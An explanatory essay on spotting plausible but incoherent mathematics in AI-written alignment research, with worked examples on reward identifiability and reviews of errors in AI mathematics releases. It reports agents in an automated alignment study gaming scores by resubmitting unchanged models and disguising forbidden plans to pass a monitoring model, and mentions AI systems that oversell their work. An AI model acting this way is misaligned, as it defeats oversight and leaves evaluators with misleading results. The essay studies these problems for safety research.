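# Catching plausible but incoherent formalism in AI-generated research

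## Alignment research done by AI systems, and the mathematics in it

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. Some of it is experimental. For example, researchers test whether a chatbot lies under pressure and look for training that stops the lying. Other work is mathematical theory about agents in general. In automated alignment research, AI agents (systems that plan and act over many steps with little human help) do most of this work.

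In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Jan Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team on aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), described a plan to train an AI researcher of roughly human level and then ask it to figure out how to do this. AI agents now do some of the tasks Leike hoped to hand over, and their output often contains formalism (the definitions, symbols, equations and proofs that researchers use to state their claims).

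AI systems write formalism fluently. Some of it is excellent, but some only looks rigorous. It can leave a symbol undefined, change a term's meaning halfway through, or include a correct theorem that is irrelevant to the question. In alignment research, a mistake like that could end up in a safety assessment, which combines many research results to judge how likely a model is to be safe. A developer relying on that assessment might then release a dangerous model.

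### Research that a benchmark can score

This risk is smaller in some automated alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a set-up in which formalism hardly matters. The three researchers, working with Anthropic, picked ten known failures of AI models, including sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief), deception (stating something the model knows to be false) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, they chose a small open model that exhibited it and asked AI agents to train the failure away.

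Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing its results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, training ran for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks.

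The score on a benchmark $b$ is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is 1, so a model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. For closed fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.57 and the geometric mean is 0.4.

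That formula is nearly all the mathematics in the scoring, and it is incomplete without a rule stated in prose. A model that gets worse has a negative closed fraction, and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so two benchmarks at −0.5 each would have a geometric mean of +0.5. Chen and colleagues specify that a benchmark at or below its baseline sets the whole score to zero. Without that rule, an agent could have moved up the leaderboard by making a model worse on two benchmarks at once.

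The agents' best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap, with deception at 82%. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

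Another experiment was closer to the 2023 plan, in which a current model helps align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on around 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

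Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In a few, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

This work is relatively safe to automate because the result doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Each short paper includes a motivation for the method, and a second monitor checks the paper against the code, but the procedure doesn't require the motivation to be right. An agent could give a muddled theory of why its method reduces deception and still get the same score. The weak point is the benchmark, which is only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues limit their findings to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure,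 and they warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Research that rests on definitions

In other alignment research, the output is the reasoning itself, and there is no score to check it against. Three mathematical terms matter here. A definition fixes what a term means, and an expression is well-defined if it picks out exactly one object for every input it is meant to cover. A theorem is a statement that follows from given definitions and assumptions. A proof is the series of steps that shows it follows.

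A good example is *Natural Latents*, in which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when two agents with different internal concepts, such as a human and an AI, can translate between those concepts. The agents make identical predictions about what they observe, but each explains the observations with its own hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee that one agent's latent is a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the second also knows the first.

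A simple exact case shows how such an argument goes. Suppose the observations split into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and one can compute the first agent's latent, $A$, from either part alone. Suppose also that the second agent's latent, $B$, accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $B$. Then $B$ determines $A$, meaning that each value of $B$ comes with exactly one value of $A$. For any fixed value of $B$, the two parts are independent, but one can still compute $A$ from either of them, so $A$ is independent of itself. This is possible only if $A$ doesn't vary once $B$ is fixed.

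Changing one phrase, so that $A$ is something one can work out from $X_1$ and $X_2$ together, makes the statement false. For example, suppose the two parts are fair coin flips and $A$ records whether they match. The flips are already independent, so $B$ can be a constant, which carries no information and can't determine whether the coins match. The two versions of the statement read almost the same, so a reader skimming for plausibility could easily miss the difference. Real data would satisfy the conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of their theorems that tolerate approximation error.

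Their work is close to agent foundations, a field that tries to give exact accounts of notions such as agency, optimisation and decision-making. A survey quoted in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, says the hope is to understand rigorously what it means for any agent to be aligned, find out what is impossible and what is necessary, and eventually use this to design systems that stay safe. A typical subject is corrigibility, the disposition of an AI to let people correct it or switch it off. The survey includes a paper by Sven Neth titled *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*.

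In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair, who works in the field, compares it to the theory of computation. Altair argues that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking against reality again. This is a fair description of how theory can work, and it also shows how much depends on the definition. If the definition of "agent" or "corrigible" doesn't capture the intended concept, the theorems that follow can all be correct, and there is no experiment to expose the mistake.

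Formalism also enters alignment research through metrics. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents worked on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They tried to raise the performance gap recovered, a metric used when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. It measures how much of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's own ceiling the strong model closes, as a share of that gap. People had devised this metric before the agents started. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect agents to begin proposing their own metrics, and they point out that a flaw in such a metric would spread to all later research that optimises for it.

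Safety assessments contain formal arguments too. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a programme in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. The end product is an estimate of

$$P(\text{Agent } N+1 \text{ is not scheming} \mid \text{evidence})$$

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The notation is exact. The number that goes into it comes largely from judgement, including judgement about how far the pieces of evidence depend on one another.

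### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues describe these differences using Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and a single project usually has parts at both ends.

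People can supervise an AI on some fuzzy tasks, such as labelling pictures, because they recognise a bus when they see one even if they find it hard to write down what makes it a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. One example is deciding how much evidence a result about a proxy, such as an honesty test, provides about whether a model is aligned. An agent that learns such a task from human approval will learn to repeat the errors that its human judges miss. In most sciences later work eventually exposes bad judgements, but in alignment the correction might come only after a developer has deployed the model.

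Leike, who now works at Anthropic, made a similar point on X in April 2026, writing that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Leike gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's agents work on scalable oversight, because progress there would let the agents take on fuzzier problems, where humans can supervise them only weakly.

Bowkis and colleagues list proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, which seems right once the statement is fixed. But someone has to choose the statement. In the example of the two agents, anyone with some training can check that $B$ determines $A$. Experts could still disagree for years about whether "one can work out $A$ from either part of the observations" is a good account of a concept that humans and AIs might share. Bowkis and colleagues note that even tasks that look crisp contain many small judgement calls.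 In theoretical alignment work, some of those calls are in the definitions, where they look like mathematics.

### How strong AI is at mathematics

AI is now extremely strong on crisp problems. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about how long it takes to solve a certain logic problem. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the work came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample. A formal version of that argument also passed computer checking, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*.

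Most mathematics, including nearly all the mathematics in alignment research, is written in ordinary prose and symbols that a proof assistant can't read, so someone must translate it first. When an AI does the translating, this is called autoformalisation.

Working theorists in alignment had found AI much less impressive earlier in the year. In March 2026, someone started a LessWrong thread titled *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One answer came from a theorist who is probably John Wentworth, since it mentions a colleague named David and a later comment tags David Lorell, Wentworth's co-author on *Natural Latents*. The theorist wrote that David tried to give tasks to language models at least once a day on average. The models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding known facts relevant to the problem. They often wrote useful code, and occasionally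 completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof by combining a few known facts. On anything novel, they were almost always useless, producing strings of words that "sound relevant" but had no coherent meaning.

This is one small team's impression, without transcripts or counts, and the models it describes are out of date. Later in the thread, someone asked whether Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol were any different, having noticed no significant change but admitting to having become lazy about testing. Someone who seems to be from the same team replied that AI had dramatically sped up their coding but was otherwise "still mostly Google Search Plus Plus". Another reply described both new models as definite upgrades at what earlier ones already did fairly well, but said it was still unclear whether they were better at the rest. Both companies have since released stronger models.

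The results of that autumn contradict "useless for anything novel" as a general claim about mathematics, but a narrower reading might still hold. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem both had exact statements long before any AI worked on them, so it was always clear what would count as an answer. In agent foundations, the exact statement is often missing, and a model has to supply the concept as well as the proof. Success on the first kind of problem is encouraging but weak evidence about the second, because nobody can check a new definition of agency the way Lean checks a proof.

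*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes AI systems that oversell their work and play down its problems, mostly on larger and less straightforward tasks. Inventing a formal concept is among the least straightforward tasks in research, so this is another, more ordinary reason for caution.

Theorists are using AI to develop the mathematics in alignment research. The LessWrong post *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026) studies an agent that can't trust its future selves to follow a plan, such as carrying out a threat when doing so would leave them worse off. The post introduces new kinds of equilibrium for such an agent and a tentative definition of coordination between the agent's counterfactual selves. It discloses at the top that the mathematics was developed "with substantial AI assistance".

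## Five ways formal writing fails

Anyone reading new definitions and theorems, whoever or whatever wrote them, can look for five kinds of failure. Each has a quick test.

| Failure | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined | An expression picks out no object for some input that the author means it to cover. | Work out its value for one simple input and one extreme input. |
| Unstable | A definition changes meaning within the text, or its value depends on an arbitrary choice that the text never fixes. | Put the definition in place of the term everywhere, then vary the choice and see whether the value moves. |
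| False | A statement has a definite meaning, but some case meets its conditions and not its conclusion. | Look for such a case. |
| Vacuous | A statement is true only because nothing can meet its conditions, or because a definition makes it trivial. | Find one thing that meets the conditions, and describe what would have broken the conclusion. |
| Irrelevant | A statement is true and not vacuous, but doesn't support the claim the author draws from it. | Assume the statement is true and ask whether the claim is now any more likely. |

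The order matters a little, because nobody can search for a counterexample to a statement before its terms have a meaning.

### Definitions that pick out nothing, or too much

Farmer (2008), in *Andrews' Type Theory with Undefinedness*, traces undefined terms in mathematics to two main sources. One is a function applied to something outside its domain, such as 1/0. The other is a description of the form "the x that has property P" when nothing or more than one thing has the property. Farmer's example is the limit of $\sin(1/x)$ as $x$ approaches 0, which doesn't exist because the function keeps swinging between −1 and 1. Phrases such as "the agent's goal" and "the optimal policy" have the same form, and it is easy to miss that "the" assumes exactly one such goal or policy exists.

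In alignment research, a reward is a number that rates an action or outcome. Suppose an agent gains a point, loses a point, and repeats this forever. Its running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles, so "the agent's total reward" is undefined.

Farmer also uses "undefined" when several objects fit a description. Here that case counts as unstable, because readers can still compute a value, though not necessarily the same one. For example, let $p$ be the chance that an agent asks permission before acting, and call the agent safe if $p$ is at least 0.5. If one spreads the possible agents evenly over the values of $p$, 1/2 of them are safe. But one could equally describe each agent by $p^2$, the chance that it asks on two independent occasions. If one spreads the agents evenly over $p^2$, 3/4 of them are safe, since $p \geq 0.5$ is the same condition as $p^2 \geq 0.25$. The share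 of possible agents that are safe has no definite value until someone chooses how to spread them out.

A definition can also be unstable because the term's meaning shifts over the course of the paper. For example, a paper might define a deceptive answer as one the model believes to be false, prove that a training method removes deceptive answers, and conclude that the model won't mislead its users. The conclusion treats "deceptive" as if it meant "misleading", but a model can mislead people using only statements it believes.

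### Statements that are false, vacuous or irrelevant

A формal claim can be plausible but false. One example is the claim that an agent that maximises the sum of two people's rewards always picks an option that at least one of them likes best. If one person's rewards for three options are (1, 0, 0.9) and the other's are (0, 1, 0.9), the sums are (1, 1, 1.8), so the agent picks the third option, which is neither person's favourite. An invalid step in a proof is the same kind of failure, because each step is a claim that one thing follows from another.

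No search will find a counterexample to a vacuous statement. "Every agent that correctly predicts all its own actions and always does the opposite of what it predicts is harmless" is true because no such agent exists. The contradiction is obvious here because both conditions are in one sentence, but it is much harder to see when they are ten pages apart.

Definitions can also make a statement trivially true. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. It calls this proof trivial and uses the result to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. Using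 the same result to claim that a model's behaviour is "consistent with human values" would be vacuous, because the behaviour is consistent with every other set of values too.

Irrelevance is harder to test for, since it depends on the claim as well as the theorem. A proof that a filter blocks every message containing the word "password" may be correct, but it gives little reason to think a model can't leak an actual password.

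### Incoherence is different from error

A text is incoherent if its terms are undefined or change meaning. A false theorem is an error, which is often easier to deal with because the theorem has a definite meaning. One counterexample refutes it and may suggest an extra condition that would make it true. A critic can't refute a sentence about something undefined, because it makes no definite claim. If the agent that keeps winning and losing a point has no total reward, no calculation can show whether "its total reward is above 0.3" is true or false.

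Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false. *Presupposition and Empty Names*, a set of teaching notes hosted by MIT, uses the example "The King of France is bald". Frege and the early Strawson held that sentences with terms that refer to nothing have no truth value, while Russell thought this one was false. According to Farmer, mathematicians traditionally side with Russell and treat a basic statement about an undefined term as false, which makes both "1/0 > 3" and "1/0 ≤ 3" false. Many proof assistants avoid the issue by giving 1/0 an arbitrary value. Any of these conventions can keep the logic consistent, but the truth value then comes from the convention and carries no information about the agent or model that the sentence is supposed to describe.

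### A worked example: the reward a policy optimises

Suppose a paper proposes to measure how well a policy is aligned by the correlation between two rewards:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\text{corr}(R_H,R_\pi)$$

Here $R_H$ is the human's reward and $R_\pi$ is "the reward the policy optimises". The formula looks fine because correlation is a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1, and the description of $R_\pi$ sounds natural.

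Now try it on a single choice among three actions. The human's rewards are $R_H=(1, 0.9, 0)$, and the policy picks the first action. The correlation of two lists $x$ and $y$ is

$$\text{corr}(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where a bar marks an average. The average of $R_H$ is 0.6333, so its deviations from the average are (0.3667, 0.2667, −0.6333), and their squares add up to 0.6067.

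The policy picked the human's favourite action, so one natural reading is that it optimises $R_H$ itself. The numerator and denominator are then both 0.6067, so the score is 1.

The reward (1, 0, 0.99) explains the choice equally well, because the first action is still the best. Its average is 0.6633, its deviations are (0.3367, −0.6633, 0.3267), and their squares add up to 0.6601. The score becomes

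$$\frac{0.1234-0.1769-0.2069}{\sqrt{0.6067}\,\sqrt{0.6601}}\approx\frac{-0.260}{0.633}\approx-0.41$$

A constant reward such as (1, 1, 1) also permits the choice, since every action is then equally good. All its deviations are zero, so the score is 0/0.

Depending on the rewards, the same policy making the same choice is perfectly aligned, somewhat anti-aligned, or has no score. Rewards that make the first action best or tied for best can produce any score from about −0.42, for (1, 0, 1), up to 1. So the definition is unstable, and it gives no score for constant rewards. A theorem about this score could still run to several pages without an algebra error.

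The choice between these readings matters if the first action becomes unavailable. An agent that optimises $R_H$ will then switch to the second, which the human values at 0.9, while an agent that optimises (1, 0, 0.99) will switch to the third, which the human values at 0. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the same example in words. A user prefers A to B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C to B, and nobody notices until the agent can no longer reach A.

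### Behaviour does not fix a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward from behaviour, and its researchers have known about this ambiguity from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), calls it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. Watching the agent for longer doesn't necessarily help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), works out exactly which rewards remain possible given infinite data of each of several kinds.

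Their framework also gives a precise form of the stability test. Data about a reward determine a quantity if any two rewards that would produce the same data also give the same value for that quantity. The alignment score fails this test, because $R_H$ and (1, 0, 0.99) both lead to the choice of the first action but give scores of 1 and −0.41. Another quantity might pass, depending on what it is used for. Someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment can often use any reward that fits the data, since optimising any of them produces optimal behaviour. This can fail badly in a changed environment. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts's team prove that, when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can take any values for actions whose consequences have changed.

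If the agent chooses with some randomness, its behaviour reveals more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that picks better actions more often, according to a known formula. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. For 10 states and 3 actions, the reward has 30 numbers and behaviour supplies 20. The paper shows that watching two agents with the same reward can determine it up to an added constant if their environments are sufficiently different or they discount the future at different rates.

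This suggests a repair for the alignment score. In a single choice of this random kind, the reward must equal the logarithm of each action's probability, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Neither the multiplier nor the shift affects the correlation, so a policy that picks the three actions 50%, 40% and 10% of the time has only one score, about 0.999. The paper would still have to exclude policies that choose all three actions equally often, since their score is again 0/0, and it would have to defend the assumption about randomness.

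The score depends heavily on that assumption. If the planner could be anything, as Armstrong and Mindermann allow, the policy might minimise its reward, and that reward could then be $-R_H$, which gives a score of −1. They show that appealing to simplicity doesn't help much, because a reward and its negative, each with a suitable planner, are about equally complex.

Another honest way to deal with the gap is to add a condition that singles out one reward. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits van der Laan and colleagues with the condition that some known policy has zero expected reward in every state, which identifies the reward exactly. A further option is to report every reward that fits, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the feasible set. For the three actions,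 the paper could then report a range of scores from −0.42 to 1. This range is well-defined once constant rewards are excluded, but it is too wide to certify anything.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares a real language model's answers before and after training to make it less toxic, and infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. A wide distribution means that many rewards still fit. The distribution narrowed as the researchers added data in rounds, and training the original model on the average inferred reward cut toxicity about as much as training on the true one. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, so a narrow distribution only means that few rewards of that form remain. The paper states this assumption explicitly, so readers can dispute it.

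Comparing two known rewards is easier. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, removes differences between rewards that never affect which policies are best, then compares the results using correlation. Correlation is still undefined when one of the rewards is constant. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids this 0/0 with a short extra clause in its definition, which divides a standardised reward by its size if the size isn't zero and otherwise leaves it alone. The paper also defines its measure relative to a named environment.

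### Mathematics that was useful before it was rigorous

Strict use of these tests would have rejected some very successful mathematics. In the mid-18th century Leonhard Euler wrote

$$1-2+3-4+\cdots=\tfrac14$$

and admitted that the equation was paradoxical. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3 and so on, so under the usual definition the series has no sum. But 1/4 isn't an arbitrary answer. For any $x$ between 0 and 1, the series $1-2x+3x^2-4x^3+\cdots$ has the ordinary sum $1/(1+x)^2$, which approaches 1/4 as $x$ approaches 1. One can also average the running totals, which gives a sequence that alternates between 0 and numbers approaching 1/2. Averaging again gives 1/4. From 1890 onwards, Ernesto Cesàro, Émile Borel and others turned procedures like these into exact definitions.

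Critics of such series still had a point. Grouping the terms of $1-1+1-1+\cdots$ as $(1-1)+(1-1)+\cdots$ seems to give 0, while grouping them as $1+(-1+1)+(-1+1)+\cdots$ seems to give 1. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel called it a disgrace to base any proof on divergent series, which seems fair without rules about which manipulations are allowed.

Paul Dirac's delta function, which physicists adopted in the years around 1930, is zero everywhere except at 0 and yet has an area of 1 under it. No function can do this, because a single point has no width. In practice, physicists used the delta inside an integral, where it followed a simple rule:

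$$\int \delta(x)f(x)\,dx=f(0)$$

A tall, narrow bump of area 1 nearly obeys the same rule, and comes closer to it as the bump narrows. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz made the rule the definition of the delta. In his theory of distributions, the delta is an operation that takes a smooth function $f$ and returns $f(0)$. The theory also limits how the delta can be used, since it gives no general meaning to the delta's square.

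In 1948 Richard Feynman introduced path integrals, which predict a quantum particle's behavior by adding up a contribution from every path it could take. There are infinitely many paths, and no ordinary notion of volume on the space of paths gives the sum a rigorous meaning. Physicists worked with a finite version. They cut time into short steps, did an ordinary integral for each, and then made the steps shorter. Soon afterwards Mark Kac showed that replacing time with an imaginary number turns many path integrals into rigorous averages over random paths. By then physicists were using Feynman's methods to make predictions that agreed with experiment.

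All three were undefined in their original form, and labeling them that way would have been correct. The label identifies a gap in the work but doesn't settle whether the work is worth keeping.

### The dispute over sketches in agent foundations

People who work on agent foundations defend their own unfinished mathematics on similar grounds. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. Defenders argue that people can sketch a problem in mathematics just as they can in words, and that physicists and economists often do. If they are right, demanding rigorous definitions at the outset would stop the search for those definitions.

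A mathematical sketch makes confirmation bias more likely. Someone who has found a model that captures part of an idea tends to notice what fits the model, and may stop asking whether it makes sense from first principles. Notation adds to the problem because it can make a guess more precise than anyone can justify.

A commenter on Altair's essay added that the success stories are misleading, because people hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful but not about the much larger amount that didn't. The commenter also argued that a researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong for the question at hand. Another commenter pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, and that many important ideas, including Einstein's about simultaneity, began as pure thought. The first commenter answered that those ideas lasted because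 scientists went on to test them.

Altair answered that the work hadn't reached that stage. After a little over three years, Altair had no theory that made strong claims, so "there's not really anything to check". Altair worried constantly about whether the assumptions matched reality and planned to look for concrete applications once there was a theory to apply. One other commenter reported a prediction from this general style of thinking, that language models would approximate an idealised method of prediction called Solomonoff induction without extra training. The commenter said an experiment seemed to support this, but called the connection "very loose".

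Altair's answer works better for experiments than for definitions. Researchers can run some checks on a proposed definition of agency long before it predicts anything. They can apply it to a thermostat, a chess program and a company to see whether it gives an answer for each, or describe the same thermostat in two ways to see whether the answer changes. The theory of computation, Altair's favourite comparison, did well on this sort of check early on. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church published definitions of computability that looked nothing alike but turned out to pick out exactly the same functions. This agreement was good evidence, obtained without a computer, that the definitions had captured something real.

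### Telling a repairable sketch from an empty one

The historical cases suggest two things to ask of a sketch whose terms are not yet well-defined. It should have at least one case in which everything is well-defined and the claim could have turned out wrong, such as Euler's series when $x$ is below 1, or the narrow bumps that approximate the delta function. Other people should also be able to follow the author's rules and reach the same answer, as physicists could with the delta function.

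It also matters whether different ways of filling the gap lead to the same conclusion. Two different methods give 1/4 for Euler's series, so a mathematician could rely on that value fairly safely even before anyone had chosen a definition. The alignment score can also be repaired, since the assumption about random choice gives it a definite value for most policies, but other assumptions that fit the same behaviour give very different values. An argument that used the score to show a model is safe would therefore rest on the assumption about how the model's choices reflect its reward, and a reviewer should examine that assumption.

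An empty sketch has no case that works. When someone asks what value it gives for three actions, the author responds with a more general definition or a new meaning for one of the terms. The risk is greater with AI-written formalism, because a language model can easily produce a fluent patch for almost any objection. A reviewer who accepts the patch still has to check that the original conclusion follows from the new definition.

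## Documented errors in AI-written mathematics

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families that each address one open problem. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the release covers roughly 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and a solution of special cases for another 27%. OpenAI included a complete Lean proof for 42% of the 372. It released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders know very little about how the model failed on the other 3,600 or so problems.

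OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within about a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. At least one of the three was about Weil classes, which are objects in algebraic geometry.

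This error is classed as "false", one of the five types of failure. A wrong sign often does no harm, but it invalidates a proof that needs two terms to cancel, because $x-x$ is 0 and $x+x$ is $2x$. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and his co-authors call such repairs normal for frontier mathematics.

### Why 3 in 722 is a floor

OpenAI withdrew, rather than repaired, three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) after someone found an error within a day. Including the 14 it repaired raises the share to 2.4%. Neither figure is an overall error rate, because both count only errors that people noticed in the first four days. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified when they came out.

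The manuscripts also depend on one another, so one error can affect several of them. A 62-page paper in the release is about whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed when they wrote. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof, much as one wrong sign invalidated three manuscripts.

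In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran an AI checker on 11 OpenAI preprints, which Liu, a co-author, lists as coming from the October release. The checker found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints survived revision.

Those 11 papers were not a random sample. Each claims to solve a central problem in its field, so they may be longer and more intricate than most, and the people who ran the checker had also built it. In a random sample, finding nontrivial mistakes in all 11 papers would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 76% of the manuscripts contain such a mistake. (If a share $p$ of papers is flawed, the chance that all 11 are flawed is $p^{11}$, and $0.76^{11}$ is about 0.05.) Given how the papers were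 chosen and checked, the 76% is no better than the 0.4% as an estimate for the whole release.

The two figures also measure different things. Many of the manuscripts probably contain a real mistake, but the share whose main result is wrong could still be small, since all 11 main results held up. The second figure usually matters more to a mathematician. For a safety assessment, which figure matters more depends on which lemma someone else goes on to use.

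Mathematics written by humans also contains many mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in the field. An AI audit found that 7 of them contained a theorem that was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. "Every finite set of numbers has a largest member" is false in the same way, because it doesn't exclude the empty set. The audit looked for misstatements and did not check the proofs, so 7 in 50 is also a lower bound on the share of papers with errors.

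*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables, in published papers about AI. It flagged an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Experts reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). Some of the 2025 authors will have used AI, so these rates aren't a purely human baseline. Still, a nontrivial mistake in a long technical paper is not by itself a sign that AI wrote it.

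### The August audit and a missing overbar

OpenAI had released a smaller set of ten results on 1 August 2026. Auditors have withdrawn their early finding that a key condition in one of the proofs was the wrong way round, so the proof can't be used as an example of an AI error that looks like rigour.

The proof is about playing $n$ copies of a game at once. Write $W_i$ for winning copy $i$, $W_D$ for winning every copy in a set $D$, and $\overline{W_i}$, with a bar on top, for losing copy $i$. If $m$ copies lie outside $D$, the condition in the manuscript amounts to

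$$\delta<\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\notin D}\Pr\left(\overline{W_i}\,\middle|\,W_D\right)$$

In words, given that the players have won every copy in $D$, their chance of losing a remaining copy, averaged over those copies, is more than $\delta$, so at least one remaining copy has a chance of loss above $\delta$. Adding that copy to $D$ multiplies the chance of winning everything in $D$ by less than $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$, each step cuts the chance by more than a tenth, which is how arguments of this type usually make progress.

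Without the bar, the condition is about winning, so it guarantees only a copy that the players win with probability above 0.1, and adding that copy may not lower their overall chance at all. For example, players who win every copy with certainty meet the altered condition, and their chance of winning everything stays at 1 however many copies are added. This counterexample shows that the objection was mathematically sound.

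In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) withdrew an objection to a formula after looking at the typeset page. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar from the formula. Under the scheme of five failures, the proof has no failure here, and the criticism counts as irrelevant because it correctly refuted a statement that wasn't in the paper. AI reviewers that read extracted text could make the same mistake.

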